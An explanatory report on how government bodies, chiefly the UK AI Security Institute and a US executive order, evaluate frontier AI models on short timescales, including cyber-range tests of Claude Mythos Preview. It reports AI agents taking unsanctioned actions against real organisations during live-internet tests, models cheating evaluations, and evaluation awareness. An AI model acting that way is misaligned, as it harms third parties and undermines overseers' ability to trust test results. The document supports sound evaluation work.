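# How government advisory bodies can evaluate frontier AI models on short timescales

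## What advisory bodies are asked to judge, and why time is short

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Since 2023, several governments have set up expert groups and technical units to assess these models themselves, because the companies that build them do most of the testing and outsiders have had no way to check the results. Governments often want an assessment before a model is released or very soon afterwards, which gives the experts only days or weeks, sometimes without full access to the model. How much to rely on their assessment depends on who the experts are, what they saw and what question the government asked.

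### Advisers, testers and regulators

Three kinds of body are easy to confuse. An advisory body is a group of experts that advises a government but cannot order or forbid anything. A testing institute is a government unit with technical staff that runs its own tests on models. A regulator has legal powers over companies. Depending on the statute, it can demand information, set conditions or impose penalties.

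In Britain, for example, one organisation took on the first two roles within about seven months and never took on the third. The government announced an AI Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million to research AI safety and advise ministers on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) opened with the seven initial members of an expert advisory board. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano came from AI research. Three members, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, held national security posts. The other two were Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair and the Prime Minister's joint representative for the coming AI summit, and a practising doctor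 who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

A board like that can tell a minister whether a supposed risk is plausible and whether it matters to the security services. It cannot find out what a new model does. For that the Taskforce was hiring researchers, on the argument that without a neutral party to develop the tests, AI companies would be marking their own homework. Ian Hogarth, its chair, wrote that when he arrived in June the whole department employed one frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later he could count over 50 years of collective experience in the field, and by the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), in its second report, put the total at 150. (Summed years are a strange unit of state capacity, but the growth was real.)

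On 2 November 2023, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced, the Taskforce became a permanent testing body. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, described the split: the safety research and the evaluations went to the new institute, while the search for public-sector uses of AI and the strengthening of national AI capability stayed in the department as policy work. The advisory board carried on beside the testers. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, still listed Bengio and the director of GCHQ among its members. (The institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025.)

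The institute did not become a regulator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explicitly ruled that out, and added that the institute would take no responsibility for release decisions and did not aim to designate any system "safe". A year later, when the institute had evaluated 16 models, Ilott and Leung repeated in *Our First Year* that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates'". They also mentioned government plans to give the institute a statutory footing. It still presents itself as a research organisation within the department.

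A body that cannot delay a release has to work to the developer's schedule, and someone else has to act on its findings before they change anything.

### How testers run an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) is a good public account of the steps in an evaluation. Cyber testing illustrates them well.

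The testers start with a question about harm, such as whether a model could help someone attack critical infrastructure. They map the pathway from a capability to the damage, which the institute calls risk modelling, and pick tasks along it. To test cyber skills, the institute relies heavily on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a "flag" in a target computer system. The testers then place the model in a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, a prompting procedure and a way to recover from errors, so that the model can work through many steps on its own.

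The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and tuning to bring out a model's best performance. Testers rewrite the prompts, adjust settings such as the randomness of the output, get around the model's refusals and, where they have the access, train it further on related material. Then they score the attempts. Capture-the-flag tasks are simple to score because the model either finds the flag or does not. Open-ended answers are harder, so experts write a grading rubric, a second language model applies it, and the testers calibrate that grader against human marks. A score means little on its own, so the institute finally compares the model with people, expert or novice depending on the risk, or with other leading models on the same tasks.

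A short review is most likely to go wrong in elicitation. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers ran out of time before they found the right prompt and tools. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. Haste can also distort comparisons between models. If testers spent months tuning their set-up for older models and three days on the new one, the new model will look like less of an advance than it is. Testers can also inflate a result by tuning on the same tasks they later score, but they can easily avoid this by keeping the two sets of tasks separate.

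Two slower methods supplement the automated tests. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model using either a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or an open goal, such as "make a lot of money". Red-teaming gives more insight than a benchmark but covers a narrower area, and the testers usually try each scenario only once. An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task, by comparing people who have the model with people who have, say, only internet search. Of the three methods, uplift studies come closest to answering the question a government cares about, but they take the longest.

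In 2024, the institute planned to use the results of quick tests to decide when to run slower ones. Automated tests would take a few days, while the most thorough red-teaming and uplift studies would take several weeks. The institute said it was an open scientific question how far the quick tests could replace the slow ones, and noted that quick tests could produce false negatives. A clean result from a three-day test therefore does not rule out a problem that slower testing would find.

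### What reviewers may see

Which of these steps are possible depends on access. The cases in this field involve five forms of it, and a single review may combine several:

- With documents only, reviewers read the system card (the developer's own published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) and anything else the company sends them, and run nothing.
- With black-box access, they send the model inputs and read its outputs, with no view of its internals.
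- With a helpful-only variant, they test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so that a failure is better evidence of missing skill.
- With the weights, meaning the model's trained parameters, they can retrain the model and study its internal workings; for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters, anyone can do this after release.
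- With staff and internal records, they can question the people who built the model and read test results that the company never published.

In its first report, the Taskforce noted that leading companies had committed to "deep model access". It was also arranging computing infrastructure for fine-tuning and for interpretability research, the study of a model's internals. In a May 2026 post, Apollo Research, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, gave a new reason for going beyond black-box access. It argued that evaluators need to see inside models because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its outputs alone are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

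An advisory panel usually relies on the testers' findings, and it may not see all of them. The AI Safety Institute said in February 2024 that it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming, and Ilott and Leung wrote that it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. A panel may therefore have to advise on a number without knowing exactly how the testers arrived at it. Security clearance for panel members helps, which is one practical reason to include intelligence officials as well as academics.

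### The pace of releases

A review window is the time between reviewers getting access to a model and the decision or release that their findings are meant to inform. Review windows are short partly because developers want to sell what they have built, and partly because findings go out of date quickly.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability score and records which model has the highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 leading models through June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. If "several weeks" of thorough work means roughly five or six, a testing institute that evaluated every new leader would often deliver its report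 as the successor came out.

Epoch treats any increase as a change at the top, even one well inside the margin of error, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant gains. The count probably understates reviewers' workload, though, because a model can need review without taking the lead. Epoch's table shows eight companies releasing models between 7 and 24 April 2026: Z.ai, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Only OpenAI's release took the top spot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 followed in June with a score of 161.0, against 161.3 for the leader, so it is not among the 17, but any government interested in frontier models would still have needed to review it.

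Releases also cluster, since the companies watch one another. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technical blog, lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released between 9 and 18 November. The UK institute tested at least one of them, Anthropic's, before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A unit with staff for one thorough evaluation at a time cannot thoroughly evaluate three companies' models in the same fortnight, so it must either choose between them or evaluate each one more quickly.

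### Four questions, and which of them a short review can address

A government that asks about a new model usually wants to know whether it is more capable than earlier models, in which dangerous area, whether its safeguards hold, and what the government should do now.

A short review is best suited to judging whether a new model is a step up from previous ones, provided the testers have prepared. If they already have a stable set of tasks and previous models' scores on them, they can run the new model through the same tasks in days. Repeating this for each model also shows how results change over time. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at just over 10% in early 2024 and at 50% in 2025. A panel without a testing institute has to rely on other people's comparisons. It can use public indices such as Epoch's, but a minister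 can learn little about biological weapons risk from a general capability score.

On the question about dangerous areas, the UK institute's priorities in 2024 were chemical and biological misuse, cyber offence, autonomous action, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. A few days of automated testing across such a list can turn up something alarming in one area but cannot show that the model is safe in the rest. The institute found that a model's performance varies greatly even between different kinds of cyber task, so poor performance on one kind is little evidence of poor performance on the others. It also warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone. The size of the danger also depends on facts outside the model, such as who wants to cause the harm and what currently stops them. Testers will not establish those facts from scratch in a fortnight, but a well-chosen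 advisory board may know more about them than the testers do.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account controls meant to prevent misuse. Testers can show quickly that safeguards fail, because one working bypass is enough. Showing that they hold is much harder, and the record so far gives little reason to expect it, since the institute found a bypass for every system it tested, as Computer Weekly reported. But the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all of a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. A short review can measure that effort, though a team that gives up after a week has learned only that a bypass would take it more than a week.

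Reviewers also need to specify which safeguards they are judging. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos is open to organisations that pass a verification programme. A finding about Fable's refusals does not carry over to Mythos, where much of the protection comes from controlling who gets access. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that today's evaluations largely cover safeguards in the model itself and leave out parts of the wider system, including access controls and monitoring after release.

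Testing cannot settle the fourth question. Ilott and Leung claimed only that evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", and the decision depends on law, cost and how much risk a government will accept. A short review can still help if the government has done some of the thinking beforehand. In 2024 the UK institute said it aimed to define capability thresholds, each with a set of tests and the results that would count as crossing it, stated in advance. Where such thresholds exist, an advisory body can spend its few days judging whether the evidence is good enough to say that a model has crossed one. Without them, it has to work out what counts as too dangerous while the release date approaches and the developer waits for an answer.

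## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general release. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company thought the model's hacking abilities so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. A government could reasonably want a second opinion on that claim, since a developer that calls its model dangerously powerful is also promoting it. By 15 April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model and two ministers had cited its findings in a letter to businesses.

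The institute also published the test design, the scores and a fair number of the weaknesses, and in May it repeated part of the testing on a newer version of the model. Its work is therefore the fullest public example of a fast government test.

### The April tests and the May retest

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute's first account of the tests, was published in April. It doesn't give the date the testers received the model, so readers can't work out how long they had to test it. A month later, the institute described the work as pre-deployment testing. The April post's only details about access are that the testers directed the model explicitly and gave it a network to work on. AISI's *Incident Report*, which covers a later set of cyber tests, describes generous access. As a trusted testing partner, the institute can switch off the developers'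 cyber classifiers (the filters that block hacking requests), and it did so as standard.

The April evaluation had two parts. The first was a suite of capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) on the two lower levels and 50 million on the two upper levels. The testers averaged five runs for each recent model. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, and completed more than 85% of the apprentice tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* described the overall picture as more nuanced than the hype.

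Each of those tasks tests one skill in isolation, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. So for the second part, the institute used a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them all. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper that reuses data from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones so that a model gets credit for partial progress.

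Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three attempts it finished. The seven unfinished attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. About four-fifths of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 comes from the three finished attempts.

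The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the test gave little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

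The retest followed on 13 May, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Anthropic had given the institute a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

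The institute concluded that a notable jump in capability can happen without a new release. A test result applies to a particular checkpoint, so a panel that receives a result under a product name should ask which version the testers had and whether customers will get the same one.

### Tests written before the model arrived

The institute can work at this speed because it writes its tests, and much of its report, before it has the model. In its 2024 lessons on third-party testing, the institute compared this routine to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a study's design before collecting data. Staff write down the risk they are examining, the tasks, the scoring and the planned analysis. They also draft the report, including the kind of headline claim it might contain. Research directors and outside advisers review the drafts before the team starts setting up the model. The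 testers agree on elicitation guidelines beforehand but choose the final prompts and settings once they have access.

This division of labour is useful for an advisory body because experts who can spare a few days may do more good by criticising the test plan months before a release than by reading the scores in the week of the release.

The institute can run automated tests in a few days, but quality checks and reporting bring the total to one to two weeks. It also planned a middle tier, between these tests and its slowest methods, that includes manual elicitation, a close look at individual successes and failures, and some work by human experts. The testing alone takes one to two weeks in this tier.

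The institute's preparation also included recording how earlier models performed. It periodically runs its automated tests on publicly available systems, and its published results for The Last Ones go back to GPT-4o, so it could immediately compare Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps with earlier scores. The institute had advised evaluators to build tests that give useful results even when no model can pass them, and the range did this by giving partial credit to models that never reached the end.

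The comparison is slightly uneven because Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, while several older models had only five at that budget and the oldest stopped at 10 million. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and the institute expected further gains beyond it. Its score reflects only the budget tested, and an attacker with more money could buy more or longer attempts.

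Reusable tests also become less useful as models improve. The institute tracks progress over the years with a suite of narrower cyber tasks, and it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that new scores remain comparable with old ones. By May, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that the institute could no longer calculate its trend measure. The limit allows the institute to keep measuring the trend, but the resulting scores understate what the latest models can do, so governments need different tests to measure the rate of progress and the present danger. The institute is now building ranges with active defences, but it will have no earlier scores to compare with the first results.

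Only one of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints finished Cooling Tower, which suggests that tests of an early version cannot fully replace tests of the final one. In 2024 the institute was considering whether to do most of its testing on "proxy" models, early versions similar enough to the one the developer will release. This would lengthen the review window without delaying the release. The two checkpoints were about as similar as a proxy and its successor could be, so testers who rely on a proxy would at least have to repeat a few of the hardest tasks on the final version.

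Reusing old settings can be as risky as reusing old tests. In late July 2026 the institute ran a cyber evaluation 122 times on seven models, with live internet access and the developers' filters off. It disclosed that in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its investigation found no evidence of resulting harm. The institute ended the runs within an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour had started. General security monitoring had caught it, as there was no dedicated real-time monitoring of these tests. In some runs an error in the instructions had made the task look impossible by permitted means. The institute had also accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and, by its own account, did not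 revisit that judgement quickly enough. It did not blame haste, but teams tend to skip checking that a task is solvable and reviewing old settings when a release date is close, so a hurried test can itself do harm.

### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts do not establish that a model succeeds 30% of the time. Suppose that each attempt is independent and has the same unknown chance of success. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical tool, gives the range of chances that fit an observed count at 95% confidence. For k successes in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

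(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the Wilson formula gives a range of about 11% to 60%. For 6 successes, the range is about 31% to 83%. For no successes, a shorter calculation is enough. A model with success probability q fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − q)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when q is about 26%. (The Wilson formula puts the upper end at 28% because it allows for error in both directions.) These calculations give the following results for The Last Ones.

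| Model | Attempts finished | Success rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | up to about 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | about 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | about 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | about 31% to 83% |

The ranges overlap a good deal, which weakens any claim of progress based on these counts alone. If Opus 4.6 and the April version of Mythos Preview were equally good, and three successes fell at random among their twenty combined attempts, Mythos Preview would get all three about one time in ten. The evidence for progress between the two Mythos checkpoints is weaker still. If nine successes fell at random among their twenty combined attempts, the newer version would get six or more nearly one time in five.

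The institute had other reasons for calling the model a step up. Mythos Preview got further on average in the range, solved most of the expert tasks and then completed the longest tasks in the narrower suite. The newer checkpoint finished a range that no model had finished before. These results are not fully independent, because one team produced them all on related skills, but they all suggest an improvement, and together they are stronger evidence than 3 out of 10 against 0 out of 10.

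Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 did as well as the April version of Mythos Preview and half as well as the newer one, but ten attempts each are too few for either comparison to show which company is ahead.

Showing that a danger exists takes much less evidence than estimating the success rate. One completed attempt proves that the model can carry out this attack on this network, and the model completed three. Uncertainty about the rate matters less because an attacker can usually try again. Even with an 11% chance per attempt, the bottom of the range, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 69% of the time.

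Supporting a claim of safety takes far more testing. Ten failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of one in four. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the testers would need about 300 attempts with no successes. At 100 million tokens an attempt, that comes to 30 billion tokens for one simulated network. The result would also hold only for the checkpoint, prompts and budget they used. For example, any reassurance a minister took from Cooling Tower in April would have been gone by the middle of May.

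These intervals cover only random variation between attempts. They do not account for the possibility that the testers used poor prompts, or show how closely a simulated network resembles a real one. The sample for that last question is much smaller than ten, because the institute had only two ranges.

### What the slower methods add

Neither post on Mythos Preview reports expert red-teaming or an uplift study. The tests measured what the model could do by itself when told to attack. A government may care as much about what a person could do with the model, which could be more or less than the model did alone. A skilled attacker might steer it past the point where it got stuck, while a beginner might not know what to ask for.

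The institute's early work shows why an uplift study needs a comparison group. In 2023 it asked specialists from Trail of Bits, a security company, to break a cyber-attack into separate tasks and score language models on each one against expert performance. The exercise relied on the specialists' judgement and did not measure how people would have done without a model. The institute concluded only that there might be a limited number of tasks in which a model helped a novice. When it compared models with web search, the two often gave about the same level of information. Sometimes the model added something by coaching the user through a problem, and sometimes it was wrong and could leave a novice worse off, which a capability score cannot detect.

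Later studies had a proper control. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* likens them to randomised trials, with participants such as novices or computer science undergraduates standing in for likely users. The results can be much more concrete than a benchmark score. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they had AI models as when they had only the internet, and that the institute tested this in a physical laboratory. A short review has no time for such a study and can use the findings of an earlier one only by arguing that the new model is at least as capable as the one the participants used.

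Human review is also valuable for checking the automated scores. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in evaluations of frontier models. A program that checks only for the flag records a success whether the model solved the problem or found a way around it, so somebody has to read at least some of the transcripts.

The institute's published lessons end with a list of what outside testers need from a developer. Testers need the helpful-only variant of the model as well as the version customers will get, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further. They also need regular conversations with the company's staff, including about its internal test results, so they can check whether their own scores look too low. The institute added that testers must be able to protect their tests, for example through a guarantee that the developer keeps no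 logs. A company that could read the questions might train on them, even by accident, and a reusable test would lose its value.

### How the findings reached ministers and businesses

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (2026). They wrote that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously assessed. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain Cyber Essentials (a government-backed certificate for basic protections), and sign up for the National Cyber Security Centre's free warning service. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, published a parallel letter in the *Financial Times* (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber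 threats*, 2026).

The ministers acknowledged that all of this was standard advice against ordinary attacks. Giving it was a sensible use of a quick result, because updating software and controlling passwords are worth doing whether the model finishes the simulated attack 11% of the time or 60%. A company that follows the advice loses little if the testers turn out to be wrong. Banning the model, or promising that it was harmless, would have needed much stronger evidence.

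The letter changed the findings slightly. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously, and included none of the following qualifications. AISI's measure covered only cyber tasks. It estimated the length of task, in human working time, that models could complete with 80% reliability under the token limit. In May AISI gave its February estimate of the doubling time as 4.7 months, against 8 months in November 2025, and added that it was unclear whether the two newest models marked a faster trend. It had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

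A week after the ministers' letter, the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services. It cited the same evaluation but described the model as "incrementally more capable" than its predecessors at exploiting vulnerabilities, where the ministers had written "substantially". A board would draw quite different conclusions about urgency from the two descriptions. An advisory body that passes on test results can prevent this inconsistency by giving officials a sentence to use that includes the main limitation.

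The evaluation involved only ten attempts, but it drew wide attention. In the week after the letter, the UK government announced that Jarvis would ask AI companies to help build automated defences for critical networks. By 11 May the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risk and planning briefings for banks, insurers and exchanges, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Kendall told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and Britain promised to publish best practice on evaluation in July.

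### Access by permission

The institute was able to test Mythos Preview because Anthropic allowed it to. No law required the company to give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September for approved partners only, and the company did not do so. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, described this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. British officials reportedly saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. In June the United States had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

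Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the gap in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes passages in which he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had received no confirmation until that week.

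The problem appeared to spread later in the month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Reports of the request relied on unnamed sources, and neither company had answered ITPro's questions by the time it published. Accounts disagree about whether the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision or came after it.

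If an American review came first, the UK institute could still test the model before its release, but a long review would leave it little time.

De Zoete argued in defence that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That is a fair point about tracking the general state of the technology, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had shown in May that two companies could reach similar capabilities within weeks of each other. But testing other models does not show how well a particular model's safeguards work, because safeguards may differ even between equally capable models. The institute also could not wait and buy access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was choosing which customers could use it. Each missed model also leaves a gap in the series of scores that helps the institute interpret its next quick test.

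By 11 October the White House had reportedly backed down. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing *The Telegraph*, credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for the UK but expected a fight over Britain's plans for international regulation. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that, when asked how secure the arrangement was, he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The announcement did not name all the models being tested or specify whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

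## The thirty-day review window in the United States

British testers can see a new American model only if the company and, lately, the White House allow it. The United States government has jurisdiction over most of the leading companies, and on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on how it would get early access to their most capable models. The order allows the government up to 30 days with each model, but participation is voluntary, so American testers formally depend on the companies' permission too.

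### What the order provides for

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instructs federal agencies and places no duty on AI companies. Section 2, on defence, told agencies to strengthen government networks and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators would find software flaws and coordinate the patches. Section 3, on the models themselves, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to design a review process.

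The process starts with classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for the results. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the defence department. The definition considers only cyber capability, so it would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

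A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government also jointly select "trusted partners", who receive the model early so they can use it to secure critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such help.

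Section 3 closes by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, interpreted the clause as the drafters' way of pre-empting the charge that they were creating a de facto licensing scheme.

The order therefore includes no step for approving or rejecting a model. It sets no deadline for the testers to report, and it does not require a developer to respond to an alarming report. Lawyers at Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*) warned that companies that decline to take part might still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners.

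### What the thirty days come before

On the day of the signing, Fortune (2026) reported that the government would vet models for up to a month before their public release. Other outlets put it the same way. The order's wording is different: the access period comes "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Trusted partners get a model before the public does, so the 30 days precede the first outside release, which may come well before the public one. (The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner.)

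The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, interprets the period this way, as does IAPS, a policy institute. The confusion may have started with an earlier draft, whose review journalists described as coming before public or "wider" release.

The difference matters for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Under the order's wording, the government's 30 days would have fallen before those partners received the model. If the period had to end at public release instead, the government would have had no date to count back from, even though outside organisations were already using the model.

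The wording also affects how soon the public gets a model. If partners hold it for two months after the government's 30 days, the public gets it about 90 days after the government first has access. Testers could use those two months to follow up on their findings, although the order does not guarantee them access after the first 30 days.

The order allows "up to" 30 days but sets no minimum, so a two-day review would comply. The period depends on the developer's planned release date, so bringing that date forward shortens the review. A developer that skips the partner stage, as one might with an open-weight model, has no partner release to count from. The order also doesn't specify how long the benchmarking should take. Since the 30 days apply to models that are already "covered", the tests that decide coverage ought to come first. If a developer approaches the government late, the testers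 would have to do the benchmarking and the review in the same month.

### How ninety days became thirty

After several postponements, the White House planned to hold the signing on 21 May. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that one version of the order allowed a review of up to 90 days before launch, and that some of the companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also gave 90 days as the maximum, based on a leaked draft. The *New York Times* reported a range of 14 to 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

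Trump called off the signing hours beforehand. He said the order could have been a "blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly phoned him that morning. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* also relays a *Washington Post* account that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Musk denied it, and Meta said Trump had dropped the order before Zuckerberg spoke to him.

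Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a 30-day review window. None of the published accounts explains why the negotiators settled on that length. The negotiators also made other changes.

| Version | Longest review | What the review comes before |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of May 2026 | 90 days | Wider or public release |
| Preference of some companies | 14 days | Launch |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | 30 days | Planned release to trusted partners |

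Sacks opposed the review because he feared that voluntary vetting would act as a de facto licensing regime and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory, according to Fortune (2026). The May draft already included a disclaimer of licensing power, but it evidently did not reassure him. Such a disclaimer is weak protection against a later mandate, because the next president can sign a new executive order without it.

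The commercial argument for a short window is strong. By Epoch AI's count, a leading model typically stays in the lead for only about seven weeks, so a company that waited 90 days while a rival declined the review could lose its lead before selling anything. The order of releases would not change if every company waited equally long, but a voluntary scheme cannot ensure that they all do. A shorter window may therefore persuade more companies to take part.

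The order's wording gives another reason to keep testing short. The 30 days come before the partners' access, so each extra day of testing delays banks and utilities from using the model to find their own weaknesses. This drawback was less clear in the May draft, which CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* described as also opening the models to cybersecurity testers in critical sectors.

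Those who want a longer window worry that testers will miss things. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the order's possible gaps include a review too short to identify risks, narrow criteria, and companies that decline to take part. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to examine models themselves. Independent testing takes longer because testers have to work out how to get the best performance from the model without relying on the developer's explanation.

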